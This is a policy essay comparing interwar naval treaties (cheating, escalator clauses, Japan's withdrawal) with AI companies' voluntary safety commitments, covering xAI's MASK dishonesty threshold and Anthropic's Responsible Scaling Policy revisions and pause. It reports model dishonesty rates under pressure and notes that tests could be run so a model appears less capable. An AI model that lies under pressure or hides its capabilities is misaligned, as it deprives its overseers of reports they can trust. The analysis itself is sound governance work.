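The attachés were generally satisfied, with the main exception in the Pacific. After the First World War, Japan governed the former German islands north of the equator, including the Marianas, the Carolines and the Marshalls. It had promised not to fortify them, but from the late 1920s American officers suspected that it was secretly doing so. Japan admitted no foreign naval observers and only a few civilians, so the United States could neither confirm nor dismiss the suspicion.

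Japanese records examined after the war did not support the charge. American forces met strong defences on several of these islands in 1943 and 1944, but Japan had built most of those defences after the treaty expired.

In this case poor detection did harm even though no breach was proven. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argues that belief in secret bases helped persuade Americans that Japan would not honor any treaty. American officers who had scorned inspection gradually came to want it. Japan could have cleared itself of suspicion by admitting visitors, though even an honest government may not want a rival's officers mapping its harbors.

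### Why governments rarely protested

Britain made no public issue of the *Gorizia*. It had learned the ship's weight while repairing it as a courtesy, and it was trying to bring Italy into the new London treaty, which Italy eventually joined in 1938. Italy could not have removed 1,500 tons from a finished cruiser, so Britain would have had to demand that Italy scrap the ship or give up tonnage elsewhere, and it could not force Italy to do either.

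The legal remedy was also far too severe for the offence. Under the usual rule, a proven violation by one party released the others from the whole treaty. No government wanted to free Japan from its limit on battleships because an Italian cruiser was 15 per cent too heavy. The Allies had faced the same problem with Germany after 1919. They had inspectors there and could punish violations by occupying German territory, but Britain in particular thought this penalty out of proportion to most violations, and the Allies used it less and less.

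Britain had another reason for restraint with Germany. The Admiralty had wanted the 1935 agreement largely because it would provide firm information about German building, and accusing Germany of false reports might have ended the reports. Uncertainty also discouraged accusations, because an estimate that could be wrong by 2,000 tons was weak evidence that another government was lying.

In the repeated-game model described earlier, detection ends cooperation. Here, detection often had no consequence, so cheating was much less likely to be punished than noticed. The overweight ships exceeded their limits by no more than about a sixth. A battleship of 45,000 tons would have been much harder to pass off as one of 35,000, so the size of the excess is weak evidence that governments knew roughly how much their rivals would tolerate.

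### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check on whether AI companies have kept a set of voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. Two researchers judged each of the 480 cases separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

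| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was about 53 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. They may have taken the promises more seriously. Their higher scores may also reflect how badly some of the promises fitted the other companies, since a company that mostly uses other firms' models has few model weights of its own to guard.

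Scores varied even more between commitments. Marking AI-generated content scored highest, at 92 per cent, but many companies got full scores because they made no audio or image models and had nothing to mark. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws averaged 34 per cent. Protecting model weights scored lowest, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven companies at zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, which does not fit the paper's own counts.) Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing information with the government.

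These scores measure disclosure. The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A zero for weight security therefore means that a company had not described its protections. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it might have had excellent ones and withheld the details to avoid helping thieves.

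The method can also produce scores that are too high, because it relies on a company's own account. Italy's declaration of 10,000 tons for the *Zara* would have earned full marks on such a scale. The scores also cannot show whether a company changed anything because of its promise, since many of these practices may have existed already.

The figures are now two years old, and the law has since made some of this disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks that cover how a developer protects unreleased weights. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025 (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A new round of scoring would probably find more documents from the largest developers, but it would still depend on the companies describing themselves accurately.

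### Seoul signatories without a framework

The easiest breach of an AI commitment to detect is a missing document. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, gives the next summit, held in France in February 2025, as the deadline for their thresholds.

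AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the sixteen original signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of these came from original signatories. The six original signatories not on METR's list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The other two frameworks came from Magic and Nvidia, which were among the companies that signed later. METR counts 20 signatories in all, so eight had no framework on its list.

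METR's list predates February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the version of its policy named there, so some of the eight companies may have published since. Some also have a partial excuse, because the commitments concern frontier models and IBM or Samsung could argue that it does not build any. But that would be a good reason to publish a short framework explaining why the company had little to report, or not to sign at all. Nobody penalised the missing companies, even though anyone could check the lists in a few minutes.

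A missing document does not prove that a company takes no precautions. DeepSeek, a non-signatory, reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues note that it did not disclose the evaluations, and outsiders therefore could not give it credit for them.

### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did publish a framework, but late. The draft that xAI (2025) issued in February covered only future models "not currently in development", and the company promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline, which fell on 10 May, as Dataconomy reported from the Midas Project's findings. In July it released its most advanced model, Grok 4, without the usual safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

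The finished framework, published on 20 August 2025, unusually set a numerical limit for releasing a model (xAI, 2025). The model's dishonesty rate had to be "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. The tester first collects the model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks neutrally to find out what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it.

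Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent for a new programming model. xAI argued that this did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It suggested that safety training might be partly responsible for the result, because that training had taught the model to answer anything that was not clearly a request for help with a prohibited activity.

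The framework had no exception for coding models. xAI wrote in the same report that it ran the usual tests because people could use this model for general chat. Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger with a coding agent, which acts on a user's files and systems. That is plausible, but xAI ran MASK without the software that lets the model act, so the score is weak evidence of how honestly the model reports on its own work.

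The limit was also lenient, since a model could lie on 49 per cent of the questions and pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted about two weeks after the framework appeared, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The coding model may therefore have been fairly harmless. Releasing it was still a clear breach, because xAI had chosen the test, the limit and the date itself.

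Later models came closer to the limit, and then the test changed:

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | MASK-Rectified |

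The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue. The model passed with reasoning switched on and failed with it switched off, so the result depended on a setting that the framework left open.

In December 2025 xAI (2025) repeated the limit in a new framework written to comply with SB 53, which meant that breaking the limit carried some legal risk. By April 2026 the company was using a modified version of the test, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). In a framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) dropped the limit along with every other numerical threshold. A release decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

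The latest score, from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, uses grading that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, since playing a role is not lying, but the card gives no score under the original grading. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the fall from 71.9 per cent came from a more honest model and how much from the new grading. The card also reports that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but outsiders cannot check this because the public framework gives no figures for those thresholds.

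Critics caught xAI because it had set a numerical limit and then published a result above it. A company that promised only "appropriate" honesty could have released the same model without an obvious breach. The naval treaty avoided this problem by setting a limit of 10,000 tons, which Italy could not delete when its Zara-class cruisers came under suspicion.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can check some claims about a released model. MASK is public, so any researcher with access to Grok could have run the benchmark, much as the Gibraltar dockyard could measure the *Gorizia*. This works only for the version customers use. Companies usually test for dangerous knowledge with the safeguards switched off, and outsiders rarely get a model in that state.

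The same xAI framework contained a second limit, but outsiders could not have known if xAI had exceeded it. The limit allowed a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a private set that xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The report on Grok Code Fast 1 gave no result for this test. xAI may well have met the limit, since it reported that the model refused essentially all harmful requests in another test.

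Other breaches would be even harder to find. A company could skip a test it had promised to run during training, or run it so carelessly that the model appeared less capable than it was. It could also protect its model weights less well than it claimed, and might not itself know if a thief copied them. A model used only inside a company never has to appear in public, whereas a warship eventually has to leave the yard, and an attaché can then photograph it.

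Outsiders are most likely to learn of such failures from employees, leaked documents, court cases or an incident too large to hide. xAI lets its staff report violations of its framework anonymously, but the reports go to xAI. Auditors with access to internal records could reveal more if they were free to publish. Historians could eventually correct the declared weights of warships because navies kept the plans and the builders' figures, but an AI company that never ran a promised test would have no result in its files.

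## Escape clauses, revised promises and withdrawal

Governments and companies can also escape their limits lawfully. All three naval treaties let a signatory exceed some limits or withdraw under stated conditions, and an AI company can rewrite its promise whenever its managers and board agree.

### The exits in the 1922 and 1930 treaties

The Washington treaty was fairly easy to end, but loosening a single limit was hard because every party had to consent to any amendment. A power at war could suspend most of its obligations if it judged that the fighting affected its naval defence. The others would then consult, and if they could not agree on a response, each could suspend its obligations too.

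A power that wanted to leave had to give two years' written notice to the US government, which passed it on to the others. The treaty could not end before 31 December 1936, so giving notice before the end of 1934 would not have ended it any sooner. Notice from any one power ended the treaty for all five. No power would therefore stay bound while a rival built freely, but a single dissatisfied government could decide whether the treaty continued.

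The London treaty of 1930 added a middle course, the escalator clause. France and Italy had stayed out of its caps on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and Britain had to measure its fleet against theirs as well as Japan's. Under Article 21, a party could exceed its tonnage limits if building by an outside power "materially affected" its security. The party had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it wanted, in which class of ship, and why. They could then increase the same class in proportion.

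Each party judged for itself whether it was threatened, so the clause was open to abuse. But the threat had to come from new warships, which other navies could see, and the other parties' right to a proportional increase removed much of the gain from inventing a threat. In July 1936, less than six months before the treaty expired, Britain used the clause to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap, a modest use of a broad right. Without the clause, Britain might well have refused the caps altogether.

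### From 14-inch guns to 45,000-ton battleships

The 1936 treaty depended on escape clauses even more, because Japan and Italy had not signed it. Its 14-inch limit on battleship guns would rise to 16 inches if either country had not accepted the limit by 1 April 1937, and Japan refused in March.

The change favoured the United States, whose designers had planned the North Carolina class so that turrets with three 16-inch guns could replace turrets with four 14-inch ones. The United States made the switch but kept the same armour, so the finished ships could not withstand shells as heavy as their own. Britain had the same right to larger guns but did not use it, because new guns and turrets would have delayed its King George V class by about 18 months and it needed the ships soon.

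Under a second clause, if a country outside the treaty built a battleship, carrier or submarine above the tonnage limits, a party could exceed them as far as its security required, after notifying and consulting the others. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan would not confirm this, and the three governments took its response as sufficient reason to act. In June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 for the time being if the other European navies did too.

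The escalator clause worked reasonably well as a way to relax a limit without abandoning it. The parties raised the limit together to an agreed figure and kept the rest of the treaty until war broke out in September 1939. However, they were guessing at what Japan was building, and the new limit was still far below the weight of the *Yamato*. Hall concludes that the breakdown of the naval system showed how vulnerable limits are when they do not cover every relevant country and type of weapon. An escalator clause eases that problem, but only by letting the least restrained country outside the treaty raise the limit for every member.

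### Japan's withdrawal

The dispute that took Japan out of the treaties began inside its own navy. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, led the delegation to Washington in 1921 and accepted a limit on capital ships of 60 per cent of the American tonnage. His adviser Katō Kanji, who was no relation, wanted at least 70 per cent. When Japan accepted the lower figure, Kanji swore that "war with America starts today!", according to a U.S. Naval Institute article.

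The difference between 60 and 70 per cent seemed decisive to Japanese planners because they believed a fleet attacking across an ocean needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. With 70 per cent of American strength, Japan would face a fleet 1.43 times the size of its own and could hope to win, but at 60 per cent the American fleet would be 1.67 times as large. The rule was crude because it ignored how much of either fleet would reach the battle, but nearly every Japanese naval officer accepted the 70 per cent goal.

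Japanese naval officers disagreed about whether to give up a treaty for a ratio of 70 per cent of American strength. Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* introduces two Japanese telegrams that British codebreakers intercepted, and the historian Peter Mauch explains in a commentary on them how the navy had split. The "treaty faction" thought that even a 70 per cent fleet would not defeat a country with America's industry. Its officers saw the navy as a deterrent to attack, and they expected an unrestricted race to leave Japan with a worse ratio than it could get by negotiating. Admiral Suzuki Kantarō said that "only the mediocre could clamour for 70 percent or nothing". The "fleet faction", led by Katō Kanji, held that the navy existed to fight the American one. Its members argued that if talks failed, Japan could reach 70 per cent by building more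 ships.

These arguments peaked over the London treaty. In March 1930 an American senator, David Reed, and the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, worked out a compromise that allowed Japan 69.75 per cent of American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only about 60 per cent in the large cruisers that both navies valued most. To soften this, the United States agreed to build its last few large cruisers slowly, so that Japan's ratio in that class would be 72.2 per cent in 1935 and fall towards 60 per cent by 1938.

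In the second telegram, the delegates in London recommended the deal. They thought the Americans had "practically recognised" the 70 per cent principle and warned that Japan would suffer if it were blamed for wrecking the conference. But under the compromise, Japan's position in large cruisers would be strongest in 1935, the year of the next conference, and would then get worse if the treaty continued.

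Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the compromise on 1 April 1930 over the objections of the Navy General Staff, which planned operations and was largely independent of the navy ministry. Its officers then accused the government of infringing the emperor's right to command the armed forces. The dispute had been about cruisers, but it became one about whether civilians could set the size of the fleet. Hamaguchi needed help from the emperor and senior statesmen to get the treaty through the Privy Council, which advised the throne on treaties. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died the following year.

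In September 1931 the Japanese army began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, without waiting for government approval. The League of Nations condemned the occupation, and in 1933 Japan announced it was leaving the League. Because Japan's government had already accepted isolation over Manchuria, it had less reason to fear isolation over the navy. Meanwhile, Katō Kanji's allies drove their opponents out of senior posts. The officers they forced to retire included Hori Teikichi, a member of the treaty faction who had written the first of the two intercepted telegrams.

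By 1934 the Japanese navy had replaced its demand for 70 per cent with one for a "common upper limit", under which Japan could build as much as Britain or the United States. Britain and the United States refused. Britain suggested replacing the ratio with building programmes that each government would declare for itself, which would have spared Japan the appearance of inferiority, but neither Japan nor the United States accepted. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for notice that would end the treaty at the close of 1936.

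Japan repeated its demand at the next conference, which opened in London in December 1935, and its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The Washington and 1930 London limits on Japan both expired on 31 December 1936, but the 1930 treaty's rules on how submarines could attack merchant ships remained in force.

The treaty faction's forecast was right. In 1941, after Congress voted for an enormous expansion of the American fleet, Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength that year to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

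### How the other powers used the two years

Japan's notice gave the other powers two years' warning that the limits would end, and Japan still had to obey them during that time. A battleship took about four years to build, but two years was enough to design one, arrange for its guns and armour, and prepare to start construction on the first legal day. The powers also had time to try again to negotiate an agreement.

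Britain used the time well. It had two new battleships ready to begin as soon as the limits expired, and the 1936 treaty gave it advance notice of French and American building. The United States did much less. Nine months before Japan gave notice, President Franklin Roosevelt had persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years, but only to bring the fleet up to its treaty limits. Congress passed no comparable law until 1938, and the United States did not begin its first new battleship until October 1937.

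Neither the American nor the British government tried very hard to keep Japan in. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Roosevelt sent a diplomat and the navy's senior admiral to London instead of cabinet secretaries, and Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin took no part in the talks. The *Washington Post* saw "no cause for excitement" in the walkout. Leaders in both countries were confident that they would win a naval race, so they did not make concessions to avoid one. A better offer might not have kept Japan in anyway, because the Japanese navy wanted parity and neither government would grant it.

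The end of the treaty also released the United States from its promise not to strengthen its bases in the western Pacific. It made little use of this freedom. In early 1939, two years after the restriction had lapsed, the House of Representatives voted down money to improve the harbour at Guam.

The notice requirement therefore prevented surprise but did not ensure that the other signatories would respond. Japan itself used the notice period well, since its designers were already working on the *Yamato* when it gave notice.

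### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Several AI safety frameworks contain a *competitor clause*, which makes a safeguard or pause depend on what rival developers do. The one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 most resembles the naval escalator clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

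These conditions are fairly demanding. If every company followed the requirement to stay more protective than its rival, no two of them could keep undercutting each other. But OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions are met. It would have to compare its safeguards with a competitor's, even though much of the competitor's security and monitoring is hidden from it. A naval power that wanted extra destroyers at least had to state the tonnage, whereas the framework's only limit on how far OpenAI may lower its requirements is that it must stay more protective than the rival.

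Google DeepMind put the point more loosely in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company argued that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and said that whether it followed its own protocols "may depend" on whether others adopted similar ones. This wording includes no trigger, no duty to announce a change and no minimum standard, so it could excuse almost any departure from the protocols.

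Meta instead built the comparison into its thresholds. Its February 2025 framework based them on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, compared with the tools already available. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might not cross the threshold. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model achieves little when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. However, two companies following this rule could justify releasing similar models by pointing to each other, and outsiders would never see either one invoke an exception.

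### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made the strongest promise of this kind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards required before the company built more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's requirement that Anthropic "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. In October 2024 the company restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

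The promise always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic had allowed for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. The October 2024 version went further, with a footnote that allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In all other cases, the rule was still that Anthropic would stop.

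Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, reversed that arrangement. For each dangerous capability, a table lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and those the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

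The gap is widest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommended that any developer of such a system be able to make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not steal and misuse the model. The company itself promised ambitious security research, thorough logging of its internal AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports. These plans are substantial, but the company could carry out all of them without meeting the standard it recommended.

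Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

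Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason, which Gallagher quotes: the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could stop the company's work while its rivals kept going, so everyone involved had a reason to hope for a different finding. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

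His argument is a serious one. Britain had a similar problem with the overweight Italian cruiser it measured at Gibraltar, because the only legal remedy was so drastic that saying nothing was easier. When breaking a rule has a severe consequence, the people enforcing the rule can become less willing to recognize a breach. But any rule strict enough to delay a valuable model would create the same pressure. Having an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold would also have relieved that pressure, without removing the consequence.

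Kaplan's argument is weaker as a reason for acting when Anthropic did. The company acknowledged in the new policy that when it gave up the promise, the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen".

### The commitments that replaced the promise

Anthropic now sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it says are not "hard commitments". It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, it must be approved by both the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can choose some of the directors. An outside expert must review any heavily redacted report that covers a "highly capable" model. In Version 3.0, this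 meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The nearest thing to the old promise is an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
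| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that it could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

No row covers a close race in which at least one leading competitor is careless. Anthropic would then have no lead to use up and no group of careful competitors to match, so it would have no duty to delay. People who worry about an AI race have roughly this situation in mind. Anthropic left it out because a pause by one company might achieve least there.

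Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular AI newsletter, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety promises worthless. The company had always called its policy a living document and followed its own procedure for changing it, so in that narrow sense it withdrew from the promise rather than breaching it. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* made a good point that if Anthropic had always meant to hold back only when others did, it could have written that originally. The 2024 footnote came close to saying this, but few readers would have taken it for the main rule.

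Other critics had expected this. As Gallagher recounts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for large training runs would not accept safety rules that reduced their returns. California's SB 53 did not prevent it, because Anthropic had filed a separate, thinner document to comply with that law.

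Anthropic had already loosened the policy in smaller ways, which it records in a public log (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next safety level so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Each change had a defensible reason, for example that rushing tests makes them worse. But the timing of the second change suggests that Anthropic was adjusting a requirement it would soon have to meet.

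### Revisions since February, and a pause without a promise

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These changes strengthened oversight somewhat but did not restore the promise. The July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), repeats that the company cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide measures.

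In the Roadmap, Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 2027 to build an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards better than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished in October. A company can evidently meet a public goal without a binding promise, although this goal improved a product's safeguards and did not require Anthropic to delay or withhold anything.

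*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports a harder case from November 2026, when Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research. Under the July version, one way to meet the threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in good part to the automation of research. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold.

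Earlier versions would have required safeguards for a model with a similar ability, and a pause if the safeguards were not ready. The November decision rests on future models, so even those versions might not have required a pause yet. Under the new version, the decision brings the company's own plans into effect and makes the competitor commitments relevant, because the same threshold defines a highly capable model. Whether Anthropic must delay now depends partly on how far ahead of competitors it believes it is. Outsiders can check little of this, and Zinner notes that the company withheld some of its forecasts to avoid helping other developers.

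On 30 November Anthropic did pause, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted it. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

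This is evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company paused alone nine months after giving up its duty to do so, and accepted the losses. The pause also weakens the company's earlier argument, since a developer that can stop for six weeks in a close race could presumably have promised to stop for at least that long. If American rivals are only a few months apart, the row of the table that requires a company in the lead to delay may seldom apply, so a future pause would again depend on what Anthropic's leaders thought best at the time.

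*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies should slow down and that the law should require it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers the announcement a step in the right direction but far too small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, slowing down for that many years would probably require an agreement with China.

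### Four weakened pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has seven outside experts grade nine AI companies. In July it reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous limits. Some of the four cited conditions that depended on competitors. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks generally.

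The finding groups together different kinds of cases. Anthropic replaced a prominent promise with a set of conditions. OpenAI kept its rule about halting at the Critical threshold, along with an exception it could invoke later, and in August it paused some training because of Astra. The institute is also an advocate, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Still, all four cases move in the same direction, and the three companies with the highest grades in the index are among them.

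The same companies have become more willing to talk about pausing together. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. OpenAI endorsed having the option to pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute points out that none offered to go first, and that they did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

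### Notice and revision compared

Japan's withdrawal and Anthropic's revision were both lawful, and both parties explained their decisions publicly. They differed most in how much notice they gave. Japan stayed bound for 24 months after giving notice, while Anthropic published Version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Anthropic's rules allow this because they only require it to publish a new version on or before the effective date. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a change, which is a real check, but this happens before outsiders know a change is coming.

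The effect on other parties also differs. Japan's notice released all five powers, so each could plan on equal terms. Anthropic's promise did not bind OpenAI or Google, so they gained no new freedom when Anthropic dropped it. Dropping it hurt people who had relied on the promise without being party to it, including employees who had joined partly because of the policy and legislators who had treated company frameworks as a basis for regulation.

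Advance notice would have let legislators and employees object while the old promise still held. It might not have changed the result, since Britain and the United States did little with two years' notice. But legislators and employees would have needed much less time to respond than a navy, which has to build ships.

### Whether a condition weakens a promise

The case for conditional promises is that parties are more likely to keep them. In the repeated-game model, a company that stops alone may gain very little from its restraint. An absolute promise requires it to act against its interests just when the pressure is greatest, and if everyone can see this, nobody believes the promise. A conditional promise can also influence rivals, since a competitor that knows Anthropic will match its precautions has less to lose by taking them. The example of the British destroyers suggests that a party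 with a lawful way to relax a limit may relax it only slightly.

Against this, the condition may never be met. Suppose a company would keep an absolute promise to pause with probability *a*. It would keep a conditional one with probability *k* once its rivals had met the condition, which happens with probability *c*. Then the conditional promise leads to a pause with probability *c* × *k*, and is the better one only if

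***ck* > *a***

If the company pauses 90 per cent of the time once the condition holds (*k* = 0.9), but rivals meet the condition only one time in five (*c* = 0.2), the conditional promise produces a pause 18 per cent of the time. An absolute promise would do slightly better even if the company broke it four times out of five. If rivals met the condition four times in five, the conditional promise would produce a pause 72 per cent of the time, and an absolute promise would have to be unusually firm to do better. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument depends as much on how rivals behave as on the company's sincerity. The calculation also leaves out pauses made without any promise, such as Anthropic's in November.

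The burden of proof also matters. Under the 1930 escalator clause, the limit stood unless a party declared itself threatened by outside powers' shipbuilding. OpenAI's clause works similarly: its safeguards stay in place until it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without them. In Anthropic's appendix, the duty to delay begins only when the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that such evidence will usually be hard to get. Without it, the company is free to continue, whereas the naval clause would have kept the limit in force.

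## How much restraint there was, and why the treaties ended

In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. This was ten months before France became the first power to exceed its capital-ship total openly, and twenty months before Britain found out what an Italian cruiser really weighed. These dates do not fit the popular story that the treaty decayed because the powers cheated and nobody punished them. Japan had also been building overweight cruisers for years, so it was hardly leaving in protest at other countries' cheating.

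The lack of penalties may still have mattered less directly. Judging that requires knowing how much the treaties restrained their signatories and what changed in the 1930s.

### What the powers gave up

The three largest navies gave up more capital ships than they kept. The first two columns below come from the 1968 study for the US government, as cited in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). The last column is the treaty's long-term limit.

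| Power | Hughes's proposal, tons | Given up under the treaty, tons | Allowed in the long run, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 846,000 | 771,000 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 583,000 | 591,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 449,000 | 415,000 | 315,000 |

Together, the United States, Britain and Japan gave up nearly 1.8 million tons of capital ships and could keep about 1.4 million. Japan gave up 34,000 tons less than Hughes had proposed, roughly the weight of the *Mutsu*, the battleship it had refused to scrap.

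These totals overstate the sacrifice somewhat, because they include old ships as well as unfinished ones that might never have gone to sea. In the 1966 thesis *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, Andrade doubts that Congress would ever have paid to complete the 1916 American programme.

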